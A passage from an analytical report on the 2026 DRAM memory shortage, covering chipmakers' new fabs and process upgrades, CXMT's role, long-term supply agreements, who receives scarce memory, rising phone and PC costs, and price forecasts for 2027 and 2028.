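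Much of the new investment will take years to produce any memory. Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026) reported that in August SK Hynix's board approved 54.3 trillion won of investment through 2031. The company will spend 35.2 trillion won on the second half of its Yongin fab, which it began building in April and aims to finish in June 2028. The remaining 19.1 trillion won will go to M17, a new fab in Cheongju.

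Micron raised its US investment plan to more than $250 billion through 2035 and started building in New York ahead of schedule (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). It also planned to spend about $25 billion across the company in the first half of its 2027 financial year, compared with the roughly $20 billion it had planned in December 2025 for the whole of 2026. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, because new sites take so long to prepare. Micron's spending can therefore rise sharply without a matching rise in bit output for two or three years.

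Chipmakers won't necessarily fill finished buildings with machines quickly either. On 28 October, SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company would put up buildings early but open the cleanrooms in stages, and adjust equipment purchases and production to demand. 정 and 황 (2026) reported his remarks in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*. Samsung follows a similar policy, which Financial News called "Shell First". With an empty cleanroom, a maker can respond to strong demand within about a year instead of three. If demand weakens, it can leave the space empty without buying machines it doesn't need.

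This may explain why some capacity forecasts are much lower than the announced plans. In February, Clark Tseng of SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, expected world DRAM capacity to grow by an average of 4.8% a year to about 2 million wafers a month in 2030, SemiWiki reported. That is roughly 420,000 wafers a month more than in 2025. If filled completely, P4, M15X and the first Yongin fab would add 470,000 to 490,000, without counting P5, Micron or the Chinese companies.

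Both sets of numbers can be right only if the makers leave some space unused or close older lines. SEMI probably also counts capacity differently, because its total for 2030 is lower than the 2.25 million other analysts gave for 2025. The forecast came before several of the schedules were moved to earlier dates, so it may now be too low.

### More memory from existing buildings

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could raise output in 2026 without waiting for a new fab. Samsung was upgrading DRAM production at P4 to its 1c process. SK Hynix was doing the same at two older fabs, M14 and M16, to make HBM and server memory, according to SemiWiki.

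These upgrades could raise Samsung's total bit output by about 9%. Samsung aimed to process 200,000 wafers a month on 1c, about 30% of its expected total. The 9% estimate assumes that each of those wafers would hold 30% more bits than before, the gain Micron reports for 1-gamma. The real gain would be lower if Samsung used some of its 1c wafers for HBM or was already producing some at the start of the year.

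If Counterpoint's 7.5% is growth in wafers, Micron's forecast implies that the industry will get 13.5% more memory from each wafer in 2026. The whole industry would have to convert lines even faster to achieve that. If each upgrade adds 30%, makers would have to move 45% of all their wafers to a newer process in one year, and still more to make up for the bits lost as HBM takes a larger share of wafers. Better yields and fewer production changes could help, but 13.5% looks ambitious. Bits may grow more slowly than Micron expected, or wafers may grow faster than 7.5%.

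Kim of SK Hynix described increasing limits on how much extra output finer processes could provide. On a June call, Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, also listed smaller gains from new processes among the reasons for tight supply, along with HBM's use of wafers and the need for new sites. Samsung hopes to begin installing equipment for its next process, 1d, in the second quarter of 2027 and to start initial volume production by the end of that year, according to *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap; pilot production eyed by end-2027* (Tsai, 2026). 1d will therefore have little effect on supply before 2028.

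Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* that by the end of July, Samsung had also shut down an older NAND flash fab at Hwaseong, moved the equipment out and begun to expand DRAM production at the site. Chen expected general-purpose DRAM capacity to rise by about 15% by the end of 2026, but it isn't clear whether that means capacity at Hwaseong or across Samsung. A company-wide increase of 15% could exceed the whole M15X expansion, while an increase at one site would matter much less. Either way, the new lines make the kind of memory that PC and server makers need, though they replace some flash production.

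### Testing the claim that only Cheongju added supply

According to secondhand accounts of Nikkei Asia's article, SK Hynix's new line at Cheongju was the only source of additional DRAM from the three large makers in 2026. This is roughly true of new buildings, because P4 was due for completion only in the last quarter, too late to contribute much that year, and the other projects would start production in 2027 or later.

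Total DRAM output could still grow without new factories. Micron expected its own DRAM bits to grow by more than 20% in 2026, even though none of its new fabs would produce a wafer that year. According to Omdia's figures, Samsung would process at least 500,000 more wafers in 2026 than in 2024 by using its existing plants more fully. That is about 42,000 more a month, compared with up to 70,000 planned for M15X, although Samsung's increase is spread over two years. The Hwaseong conversion was either part of this increase or in addition to it.

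Counterpoint's growth rate, from the same article, also contradicts the claim if the rate refers to wafers. Growth of 7.5% from 2.25 million wafers a month would add about 169,000 a month. M15X could supply at most 70,000 of those, or around 40%, and its average over the year would be lower because SK Hynix was adding machines gradually. The rest would have to come from other plants. Nikkei Asia was probably referring to new production lines, and others repeated this as a broader claim about supply.

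### CXMT's expansion and who can buy from it

CXMT is adding supply outside the three large companies' plans. Its DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 716% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth of any supplier, according to Counterpoint figures reported by Benzinga. Most of that increase could have come from higher prices. Micron's DRAM revenue grew fivefold over the same period and CXMT's grew about 8.2-fold, so CXMT's revenue relative to Micron's rose by a factor of about 1.6.

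CXMT reportedly sold memory at half its rivals' prices. If it had since raised its prices to match theirs, that alone could have doubled its revenue relative to theirs. CXMT may well have produced much more memory, but its revenue isn't enough to determine whether its output grew faster than Micron's.

In April, Wccftech reported that CXMT and YMTC were working on three new fabs that would double their combined output. One was already operating, and the other two were due to start later in the year. Wccftech did not say how many of the fabs belonged to each company, and YMTC mainly makes flash memory, so the doubling can't serve as an estimate of CXMT's DRAM expansion.

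Not every buyer can use CXMT's extra memory. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act passed in December 2022 will bar federal agencies from buying certain products that contain CXMT chips. A computer maker that sells to the US government would have to keep those chips out of the affected models, and might find it simpler to avoid them altogether. US export controls also restrict China's access to equipment for making advanced DRAM, which makes it harder for CXMT to match its rivals' newest products. Buyers unaffected by the ban still have to test CXMT's parts in their own products.

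Some PC and laptop makers were considering Chinese memory anyway, according to heise. CXMT can also help companies that never buy from it, because if Chinese cloud companies buy more DDR5 from CXMT, Samsung and SK Hynix have more left for everyone else. This only works where the products are interchangeable, so it helps much less with HBM.

Counterpoint's MS Hwang told Benzinga that Chinese capacity alone was unlikely to end the current high prices soon. He also expects that the DRAM makers' expansions will not add significant supply before 2028. The dates for P5, Yongin and Idaho are consistent with that view, but Hiroshima will probably come later.

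## May to November 2026: who gets the available memory

Little new capacity was due before 2028, so the DRAM makers had to choose which customers would get the memory they could already produce. On 30 April 2026, Samsung executive Kim Jaejune told analysts that the company's supply "falls far short of customer demand", according to Daily Sabah's *Samsung chip income soars nearly 50-fold for record quarterly profit*. Samsung had already signed binding multi-year contracts with some customers but didn't disclose their names or the terms.

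Over the summer, the makers revealed that customers that could promise years of purchases and pay a deposit were securing memory until 2030 under these agreements. Other customers had to compete for what was left.

### What customers sign

Micron has published the most detail. It announced 16 "strategic customer agreements" on its call of 24 June, transcribed in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. Four are with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller companies, mainly in the car industry. The agreements typically run from 2026 to the end of 2030, but those with car companies generally last three years. Together they cover about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume over the period and a third of its flash.

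The agreements are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay for the volume they committed to even if they no longer want it. Micron said on the call that it also expected to receive $22 billion in financial guarantees, although Fortune (2026) wrote that it had already collected the money. S&P Global put the cash deposits at about $18 billion and the letters of credit (banks' promises to pay) at about $4 billion. Customers who walk away lose their money, according to Fortune. Those who stay get their deposits back, mostly in the second half of the term.

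The largest agreements keep the price of existing products between a floor and a ceiling, and the ceiling is generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The average DRAM price then rose by about 20% in the third quarter, as revenue grew by 24.5% and bit shipments by about 4%. If prices rose another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, in line with TrendForce's forecast for conventional DRAM, a customer with that ceiling would be paying roughly a quarter less than the market price.

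Headlines often valued Micron's agreements at $100 billion. This is the minimum revenue that 14 of the 16 agreements guarantee, at the lowest prices and volumes they allow, and it includes flash. In the quarter to May, Micron earned $31.3 billion from DRAM and $9.9 billion from flash. A fifth of that DRAM revenue and a third of that flash revenue come to about $9.6 billion a quarter, or $172 billion over the four and a half years to the end of 2030. The guaranteed $100 billion is 58% of that, which suggests that the minimum prices are very roughly 40% below those of spring 2026. Micron's costs were about 15% of revenue in the quarter to May, so with the same costs it would still have a gross margin of about 74% at those prices.

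Samsung's agreements have similar protections. They last five years, and each year the two sides can negotiate a one-year extension, according to Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Accumulates 168 Trillion Won in Cash…Memory Leads, Foundry Revives* (2026). Customers make large advance payments that work like deposits. Samsung had received about a quarter of the total by the end of July, but it keeps the amounts confidential. In Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Finalizes Long-Term Contracts with Five Big Tech Companies* (2026), Kim said Samsung had also set a floor price for general-purpose products, to spread the risk of investing in new capacity.

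Less is known about SK Hynix's terms. Money Today's *Memory semiconductor shortage triggers rush for 'long-term contracts'* reported that it had signed typical five-year agreements with key customers, as Samsung and Micron had. Nanya, a much smaller Taiwanese maker, has put 50% of its capacity under agreements that reserve a volume for customers but let the price follow the market.

| Maker | Share covered | Usual length | Price terms | Customer's guarantee |
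|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Target of 60–70% of DRAM and NAND capacity | Five years, extendable each year | Floor for general-purpose products | Advance payments |
| SK Hynix | – | Five years | – | – |
| Micron | About 20% of DRAM volume in June 2026; target of half or more of company revenue | Five years; three for car companies | Floor and ceiling in the largest agreements | Take-or-pay terms, deposits and letters of credit |
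| Nanya | 50% of capacity | At least two years | Flexible | – |

These contracts are much firmer than the letters of intent that Samsung and SK Hynix signed with OpenAI in October 2025, and they make duplicate orders expensive.

### How much of Samsung's capacity is already taken

By July, Samsung had signed agreements with the five largest data-centre operators, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and was close to signing five more AI customers. It expected the agreements to cover 60% to 70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity once those talks ended, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약"*. It wanted to keep the rest for short-term demand and new customers.

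By 29 October, Samsung had signed ten large customers and was negotiating with another ten. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*, reported that the 60% to 70% was a target for the company's capacity in 2030. If Samsung's capacity grew by half by then, 65% of it would nearly equal its entire present capacity. A buyer therefore can't use the target to work out how much of Samsung's memory will be available in 2027.

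Some press reports claimed more than Samsung did. On 20 October, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom* (Shaik, 2026) reported five-year contracts for 70% of Samsung's general-purpose DRAM and all its HBM. Nine days later, Samsung still described 60% to 70% as a goal it was approaching. In late November, *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (Shaik, 2026) reported that customers had taken "most" of the company's capacity through 2029. "Most" could refer to the same 60% to 70%, and it doesn't mean that Samsung has nothing left to sell.

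Micron had already sold about 75% of its 2027 capacity by late November, according to EconoTimes. In June, its long-term agreements covered 20% of its DRAM volume. Micron may have signed more of these agreements since then, but makers can also sell next year's output through ordinary contracts, so the 75% figure doesn't show how much capacity is under long-term agreements.

### Who comes first

Samsung signed agreements with the largest cloud companies first and other AI customers next, which is a good indication of its priorities. By October, phone and car companies were asking for agreements too. In July, when nearly every customer wanted an agreement and Samsung didn't have enough capacity for them all, Kim said the company was concentrating on customers who could guarantee their future demand.

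Micron's results for the quarter to 28 May 2026 also give some idea of who was getting more memory. The revenue and margins in this table come from Micron (2026), and the comments on volume come from its June call. All the figures include flash.

| Micron's business unit | Revenue growth in one quarter | Gross margin | Bits shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory | 78% | 83% | Up |
| Core data centre | 103% | 87% | Not given |
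| Phones and PCs | 49% | 87% | Down |
| Cars and embedded products | 71% | 79% | Up |

Phone and PC makers received less memory even though Micron's gross margin on their products was as high as in its core data-centre business and higher than in cloud memory. Micron therefore more likely favoured cloud customers for their long commitments and expected growth than for higher immediate profits. Car companies buy much less than cloud companies but did better than phone and PC makers. Micron had signed agreements with nine small customers from the car industry and had started making DDR4 in Virginia for cars, industrial equipment and other products that still need it.

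As agreements cover more of the output, customers without one absorb more of the shortage. Suppose a maker produces 100 units and delivers 60 to customers with agreements and 40 to everyone else. The next year it produces 110 units but has promised 80 of them. The other customers get 30, a quarter less than before, although output has risen by 10%.

Buyers without agreements may not get all of those 30. Samsung said in October that customers with agreements had asked for more memory during their existing terms, and that it had little room to provide it. Any extra would have to come from the share Samsung had kept for other buyers.

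### Reported fill rates

In March, Micron expected to meet only about half to two-thirds of customer demand in the medium term, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. In August, Kim Dong-won, head of research at KB Securities, told Money Today that large technology companies were getting 60% to 70% of the memory they wanted in the third quarter. In November, Kota Nosaka, the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said customers were getting about 50% of the memory they requested. The table lists earlier estimates.

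| Period | Source | Customers and product | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | Han and Chen | Large buyers of server DRAM | 70% |
| Late 2025 | Tom's Hardware | Smaller computer makers and distributors | 35–40% |
| March 2026, looking ahead | Micron | Micron's customers | 50–66% |
| Spring 2026 | PC Gamer | Samsung's DRAM customers | 70% |
| Q3 2026 | Kim Dong-won, KB Securities | Large technology companies, all memory | 60–70% |
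| November 2026 | Kota Nosaka, Micron | DRAM customers, presumably Micron's | About 50% |

These estimates cover different products, customers and periods, so they can't be averaged to show that the world had about 60% of the DRAM it needed. KB Securities' estimate includes flash, for example, and Nosaka's doesn't. Kim Dong-won gave his figure around 8 August, more than seven weeks before the end of the quarter, so part of it must have been a forecast.

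Calculating an average would also require each group's share of total requests, which nobody has published. If large companies request 90 units and get 65% of them, while small ones request 10 and get 35%, the combined fill rate is 62%. A simple average of the two rates would be 50%.

Another problem is that unfilled orders can carry over from one year to the next. Kim Dong-won and Samsung's Kim Jaejune both expected unfilled demand from 2026 to do so. Suppose customers need 100 units this year and receive 65. Next year they need another 100 and still want the missing 35, so they request 135. If the makers deliver 80, the fill rate falls from 65% to 59%, even though supply has grown by 23% and covers 80% of that year's new needs.

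Delays have a similar effect. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a large server maker, has reported lead times of more than 40 weeks, according to EconoTimes. An order that takes that long could count as unfilled for three quarters in a row, even if the customer eventually receives all of it.

The two Micron figures are the safest to compare because they come from the same company. Nosaka's 50% is at the bottom of the range Micron gave in March, which suggests that its customers' position had not improved and may have got worse. But the March range was a medium-term expectation, so even this comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

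Requests for future years are larger still. In July, SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said customers wanted five to six times the current supply within five years, Money Today reported. Supply would have to grow by 38% to 43% a year to meet those requests. The lower figure is very close to the growth makers would need if Nikkei Asia's 60% were a share of total demand in 2027. But customers had a strong incentive to ask for more than they needed, and Chey didn't say how many of these requests came with a commitment to pay.

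### What is left for module makers

Independent module makers are among the last to be served, because they can rarely promise the volumes that a cloud company can.

On 27 October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources had warned the largest makers would supply 30% to 50% less DRAM over the following two or three quarters. The sources were probably describing supply to module makers and other buyers without priority, since the makers' total output was still growing.

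Supply to buyers without agreements could fall by 40% even while total output grows. If those buyers normally received 30 of every 100 units, the cut would free 12 units for customers with agreements, who would get 17% more memory without any increase in production.

Apacer, a Taiwanese module maker, had already given a worse warning in July, when its chief executive said that chip supply to module makers could fall by more than 70% in 2027 compared with 2026, according to *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (Uko, 2026). Apacer had stockpiled $383 million worth of memory and raised another $124 million to secure more. At September's contract price for DDR5, $383 million would buy the chips for about a million 16-gigabyte modules.

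Apacer's spending suggests it took its own warning seriously. But a company with a large stockpile also gains if customers expect a shortage and buy early. If other module makers stockpile too, they will make chips harder to find for several months, then need fewer new ones while they use up their stock. The 70% figure is best treated as one supplier's worst case.

Small module makers have few good alternatives. They can buy on the spot market, pay in advance for stock, or use chips from CXMT and Nanya where their customers accept them. But half of Nanya's capacity is already under agreement, so even the smaller manufacturers have less to sell to buyers without a contract.

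### AI agents need the same memory as PCs and phones

Early in the AI boom, data centres competed with PC makers for memory mostly indirectly, through the wafers that went to HBM. AI agents have made that competition much more direct.

An agent uses a language model, usually running on graphics processors, to decide what to do next. It may then run a program, search files or operate a web browser, and much of that work happens on ordinary CPUs. The computer has to keep the programs and their data in memory while the agent works, so a company running thousands of agents at once needs many CPU servers, each full of conventional DRAM.

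On its June call, Micron said data centres were adding whole racks of CPUs to coordinate AI agents and run their programs. It raised its forecast for growth in the number of servers sold in 2026 from the low double digits to a high-teens percentage. It expected sales of traditional servers, which have no AI processors, to grow by a mid-teens percentage.

These servers use DDR5, as most new PCs do. A DRAM maker can switch from PC memory to server memory much more easily than from DDR5 to HBM, because it needs no extra stacking equipment and doesn't lose two-thirds of the bits on each wafer. A cloud company that offers a higher price can therefore take supply from a PC maker within a quarter or two.

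Phone makers face the same competition for LPDDR. In June 2026, Micron was producing large volumes of LPDDR5X for SOCAMM2 server modules while increasing production of the same type of memory for a leading phone maker. A CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has as much DRAM as about 95 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Data centres could take enough DRAM to reduce the supply for everyone else. Micron expected them to receive more than twice as many DRAM bits in 2026 as in 2024. It forecast that the industry's total would grow by a high-teens percentage in 2025 and by a percentage in the low to mid 20s in 2026, or about 45% over the two years. If data centres took more than 45% of all DRAM bits in 2024, other buyers together would receive fewer bits in 2026 than in 2024. If data centres took 40%, other buyers could get at most 9% more.

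Data-centre operators were short of memory too. Micron noticed that customers were limiting the increase in DRAM per server to equip more servers with the memory they had.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that it was "quite terrible" that personal computers held so much of the world's limited DRAM. After a backlash, he said people had taken his remarks out of context, TechRadar reported. He met about 50 Samsung executives two days after the podcast came out, but neither OpenAI nor Samsung has announced a supply agreement from that meeting.

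### Fewer phones and PCs, at higher prices

Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar. Earlier in the year, IDC had forecast a 13% fall in annual phone sales, and Gartner had forecast a fall of about 10% in annual PC sales. The third-quarter decline was steeper than both forecasts, though a single quarter can't prove either wrong. Some manufacturers couldn't get enough memory and some customers wouldn't pay the higher prices, but the shipment figures don't separate these two causes.

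Rising DRAM prices are a particular problem for makers of cheap computers. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight 16-gigabit DDR5 chips, which together cost about $70 at contract prices in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. A laptop maker paying the full September contract price would spend more than three-quarters of the price of a $500 laptop on DRAM alone.

Memory makes up a large part of a cheap phone's cost, even though cheap phones have less of it. Nikkei Asia's April article put memory's share at nearly 40% by mid-2026, up from about 20%. If the other parts cost the same as before, the memory became 2.7 times as expensive and the whole phone cost a third more to make. The estimate is plausible because contract prices for conventional DRAM had nearly tripled by the first quarter. Prices kept rising, so the share had probably passed 40% by autumn for any cheap phone that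 still had the same amount of memory.

Device makers have passed at least some of the higher cost of memory on to customers. In June, Micron expected the phone and PC industries to earn more revenue in 2026 while selling fewer devices, which is possible only if the average price rises. If phone sales fell by 13%, the average phone would have to cost about 15% more to keep revenue level. Some of that increase would come from people buying more expensive models, so the price of a given model may have risen by less.

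Samsung is the world's largest memory maker, but it couldn't protect its own phone business from a loss. Samsung (2026) reported an operating loss of 0.7 trillion won for its mobile and networks businesses in the second quarter, on revenue of 33.2 trillion won, and attributed the fall in earnings to component costs. TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026) described this as the mobile division's first quarterly loss. The loss came despite strong sales of Galaxy phones and higher revenue than a year earlier. In the same quarter, Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 89.2 trillion won.

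According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the July call, Samsung also expected its phone shipments to fall over the full year and warned that its display business might sell fewer screens because scarce memory was making devices more expensive. The mobile and networks businesses made another operating loss in the third quarter.

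## The estimate against output, prices and forecasts in late 2026

The world's DRAM makers took in just under $200 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while memory costs were pushing Samsung's phone business into a loss. Counterpoint put the increase from a year earlier at 369%. TrendForce's figures show a 365% rise, from the $41.4 billion reported in *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) to $192.6 billion.

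### What the makers shipped

Counterpoint also estimated that bit shipments grew by about 4% from the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). News reports often put this number next to the yearly rise in revenue, which makes it look like a year's growth.

Four quarters of 4% growth would compound to 17% a year. The table compares this annual rate with the growth rates behind the April article. The last two rows use the earlier assumptions that Micron's "low 20s" means 22% and that bits per wafer rise by 13.5% a year.

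| Growth rate | Measure | Per year | Per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, according to Counterpoint in April | Probably wafers | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Needed to end the shortage, according to Counterpoint | Probably wafers | 12% | 2.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Bits shipped | 17% if it continued | 4% |
| Micron's March forecast for the industry in 2026 | Bits | 22% | 5.1% |
| Needed to end the shortage, if the 12% is for wafers | Bits | 27% | 6.2% |

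The third quarter was slow compared with both bit rates. If Counterpoint's April rates were for bits, the makers were already growing faster than the 12% that was supposed to end the shortage, while prices were still rising steeply. A single quarter can't end a shortage, so this only weakly supports the view that the rates are for wafers.

In March, Gartner's Pant forecast that DRAM revenue would grow by 151% in 2026 and prices by 125%. That implies growth in bits of only about 12% (2.51 ÷ 2.25), about half of Micron's forecast. If Counterpoint was as cautious as Gartner, 7.5% growth in bits is less surprising than it looks next to Micron's number.

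Third-quarter shipments were probably close to what the fabs produced, because makers had little stock left to sell. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reported TrendForce's finding that suppliers' inventories were at historic lows.

Counterpoint's revenue and average price also give the amount of memory sold:

$200 billion ÷ $1.90 per gigabit = about 105 billion gigabits

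That is 13 billion gigabytes, enough for more than 800 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Using TrendForce's revenue instead gives 101 billion gigabits.

If a supply of 105 billion gigabits met 92% of demand, buyers needed 114 billion, but if it met only 60%, they needed 175 billion. Revenue and shipment figures can't show which demand figure is closer, because they don't include the memory that customers wanted and didn't get.

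### Contract prices since April

Prices rose much more slowly in the second half of 2026 than in the first. All the forecasts in the table are TrendForce's. The server memory forecast comes from DRAMeXchange, its price-tracking site, the fourth-quarter forecast for conventional DRAM from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), and the 2027 forecasts from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

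| Quarter | Measure | Change from previous quarter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | Contract price, conventional DRAM | 93–98% | Actual |
| Q2 2026 | Revenue, all DRAM | 59.5% | Actual |
| Q3 2026 | Contract price, server DRAM | 13–18% | Forecast in July |
| Q3 2026 | Average price, all DRAM | About 20% | Calculated from revenue and shipments |
| Q4 2026 | Contract price, conventional DRAM | 10–15% | Forecast |
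| Q1 2027 | Average price, conventional DRAM | 5–10% | Forecast |
| Q2 2027 | Average price, conventional DRAM | 3–8% | Forecast |
| Q3 2027 | Average price, conventional DRAM | 0–5% | Forecast |
| Q4 2027 | Average price, conventional DRAM | 0–5% | Forecast |

Revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter, so the average price rose by no more than that unless bit shipments fell.

The third-quarter increase was slightly above TrendForce's July forecast for server memory. According to Evertiq, TrendForce attributed the rise in contract prices mainly to extra RDIMM orders that North American cloud companies placed after signing long-term agreements.

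An expert quoted by the investment bank Jefferies had predicted much larger increases in memory prices, of 40% to 50% in the third quarter and 30% to 40% in the fourth, according to Wccftech's *Expert Warns Memory Prices Will Climb Up To 50% Per Quarter*. Those increases would have roughly doubled prices in six months. The measured 20% rise in the third quarter and TrendForce's forecast for the fourth give a combined increase of about 32% to 38%.

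On 6 November, TrendForce expected price increases to accelerate in the first quarter of 2027, TechRadar reported. By 18 November, it was forecasting a smaller increase for that quarter than for the fourth quarter of 2026. Under the later forecast, prices would still be 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

### Why slower price rises don't mean the gap is closing

TrendForce estimated that price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of purchased volume, so a customer without a ceiling could face a much steeper rise than the average. If 45% of the volume had already reached its ceiling, the price of the rest would have to rise by 18% to 27% to produce an average increase of 10% to 15%.

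The same dollar increase is also a smaller percentage of a higher price. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48 in September, so a 10% increase would add $4.80, more than half the chip's price in October 2025.

PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay for DRAM. If they buy less as a result, prices will rise more slowly even if DRAM output doesn't increase. In July, DRAMeXchange said phone companies were increasingly cautious about production and purchasing because the higher retail prices they needed to cover memory costs were likely to hurt sales.

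The size of a price rise is also a poor guide to the size of a shortage. If bit shipments grew by about a fifth in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the average DRAM price roughly quadrupled. How much demand that removes depends on how strongly buyers react to prices:

- If a 10% price rise reduces purchases by 0.6%, a fourfold price reduces them by 8%.
- If a 10% price rise reduces purchases by 3.5%, a fourfold price reduces them by 40%.

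Either shortfall is therefore consistent with 2026 prices. The smaller one is easier to believe because cloud companies kept ordering at almost any price, although phone and PC makers responded more strongly to prices.

Slower price rises can still be an early sign that a shortage is easing. Stronger evidence would be suppliers rebuilding their stocks or lower prices for buyers without a contract. Han reported in October that price growth had slowed sharply while the shortage was getting worse.

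### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all expected supply to remain tight in 2027. The head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary expected the market to tighten further in both 2027 and 2028. The makers cited the time it takes to build cleanrooms, the wafers that HBM uses and the growth of AI agents.

All three DRAM makers gain if customers believe the forecast and sign long contracts at high prices, but their heavy spending on new fabs makes it more credible. In its second-quarter update, TechInsights expected them to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

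Some smaller companies agree with them. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) expected the imbalance to worsen as makers signed more long-term agreements, and quoted Gerry Chen, general manager of the module maker Team Group. Module makers also gain when customers buy early.

In July, TrendForce also expected the gap to widen in 2027. According to its release, new fabs would start increasing production only in the second half of 2027, and substantial output would follow in 2028. It expected server shipments to grow by more than the 17% it recorded for 2026, and each AI server to need more memory. Phone and laptop sales would fall for another year, but not by enough to balance the market.

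Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, was more optimistic. In September it predicted that the gap would narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity expanded and demand patterns shifted, according to *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026). It expected the market to keep growing through 2028, with a possible pullback in 2029 as AI applications changed. Under this forecast, the shortage could still last throughout 2027. The forecast is less convincing because the plants due to open in 2027 can't add much memory that year, so most of the improvement would have to come from older fabs, CXMT or weaker demand.

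TrendForce moved towards this view in late November. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports that on 25 November, TrendForce still expected DRAM to be short throughout 2027, but with smaller price increases each quarter and possibly none in the second half. Two days later, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for all DRAM products would start falling in the first quarter of 2028.

Some Chinese cloud companies had begun to cut the server memory they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American cloud companies immediately bought what they gave up. TrendForce also listed several things that might reduce demand later:

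- The results of the US midterm elections could slow the construction of data centres.
- Nvidia could change how it helps finance "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI.
- New US export rules limit the supply of advanced AI chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reported that buying had slowed only slightly and that TrendForce thought the effect of these events was still unclear. TrendForce therefore published two scenarios. In its base case, DRAM bit supply keeps growing strongly through 2028, server growth slows that year, and prices fall. In its pessimistic case, server makers cut orders, companies throughout the supply chain run down their inventories, and conventional DRAM prices start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027.

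TrendForce's revenue forecast shows how limited the downgrade was. 第一财经's *机构：预估2027年存储器产值增速放缓* (2026) gave its new figures for 2027 as $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for flash. The total, almost $1.57 trillion, is about 23% more than the $1.28 trillion that TrendForce (2026) had forecast for the whole memory market in May. The November figures were cut from an even higher forecast made after May.

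The $1.15 trillion forecast for DRAM revenue in 2027 is 69% more than in 2026, but more than half of that growth would occur even if prices and shipments stayed at their levels from the fourth quarter of 2026. This helps reconcile the forecast with prices that barely rise. Growth of 69% implies revenue of about $680 billion in 2026. The makers earned $444 billion of that in the first three quarters, which leaves $236 billion for the fourth. If revenue stayed at that level in each quarter of 2027, it would total about $945 billion, or 39% more than in 2026.

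HBM could supply some of the remaining growth. The three large makers set HBM prices once a year, so those prices lagged behind conventional DRAM prices in 2026. DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecast that HBM contract prices would rise severalfold in 2027. In November, TrendForce forecast 2027 HBM4 prices of $3 to $5.50 a gigabit. The average price of all DRAM could therefore rise even if DDR5 prices stayed flat.

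Counterpoint's view of 2027 was similar to TrendForce's. It expected smaller price increases through the first quarter and stable prices from around the middle of the year. 凤凰网 reported that Counterpoint expected prices to remain strong throughout 2027 because the main new fabs were not due to start production until 2028 and long-term agreements supported prices.

| Forecaster | Date | 2027 | 2028 and later |
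|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's Japanese subsidiary | November | Tighter | Tighter |
| TrendForce | July | Gap widens, prices rise | Substantial output from new fabs |
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows significantly | Growth in 2028, possible pullback in 2029 |
| Counterpoint | November | Prices strong but stable from about mid-year | Main new fabs start production |
| TrendForce, base case | November | Shortage continues, prices may stop rising | Prices fall from the first quarter |
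| TrendForce, pessimistic case | November | Prices fall from the fourth quarter | Steeper falls |

*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the manufacturers'. The two forecasts differ about 2028 but much less about 2027, when both TrendForce and the manufacturers expect DRAM to remain short.

Research firms have a less direct interest in prices than the makers do. TrendForce sells reports and price data that are useful to both buyers and sellers. It can gain attention with a striking forecast, but its reputation suffers if the forecast is wrong. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, lowered its 2027 DRAM price forecast after some Chinese order cuts, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026). GF continued to favour Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, so the cut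 went against its own recommendations.

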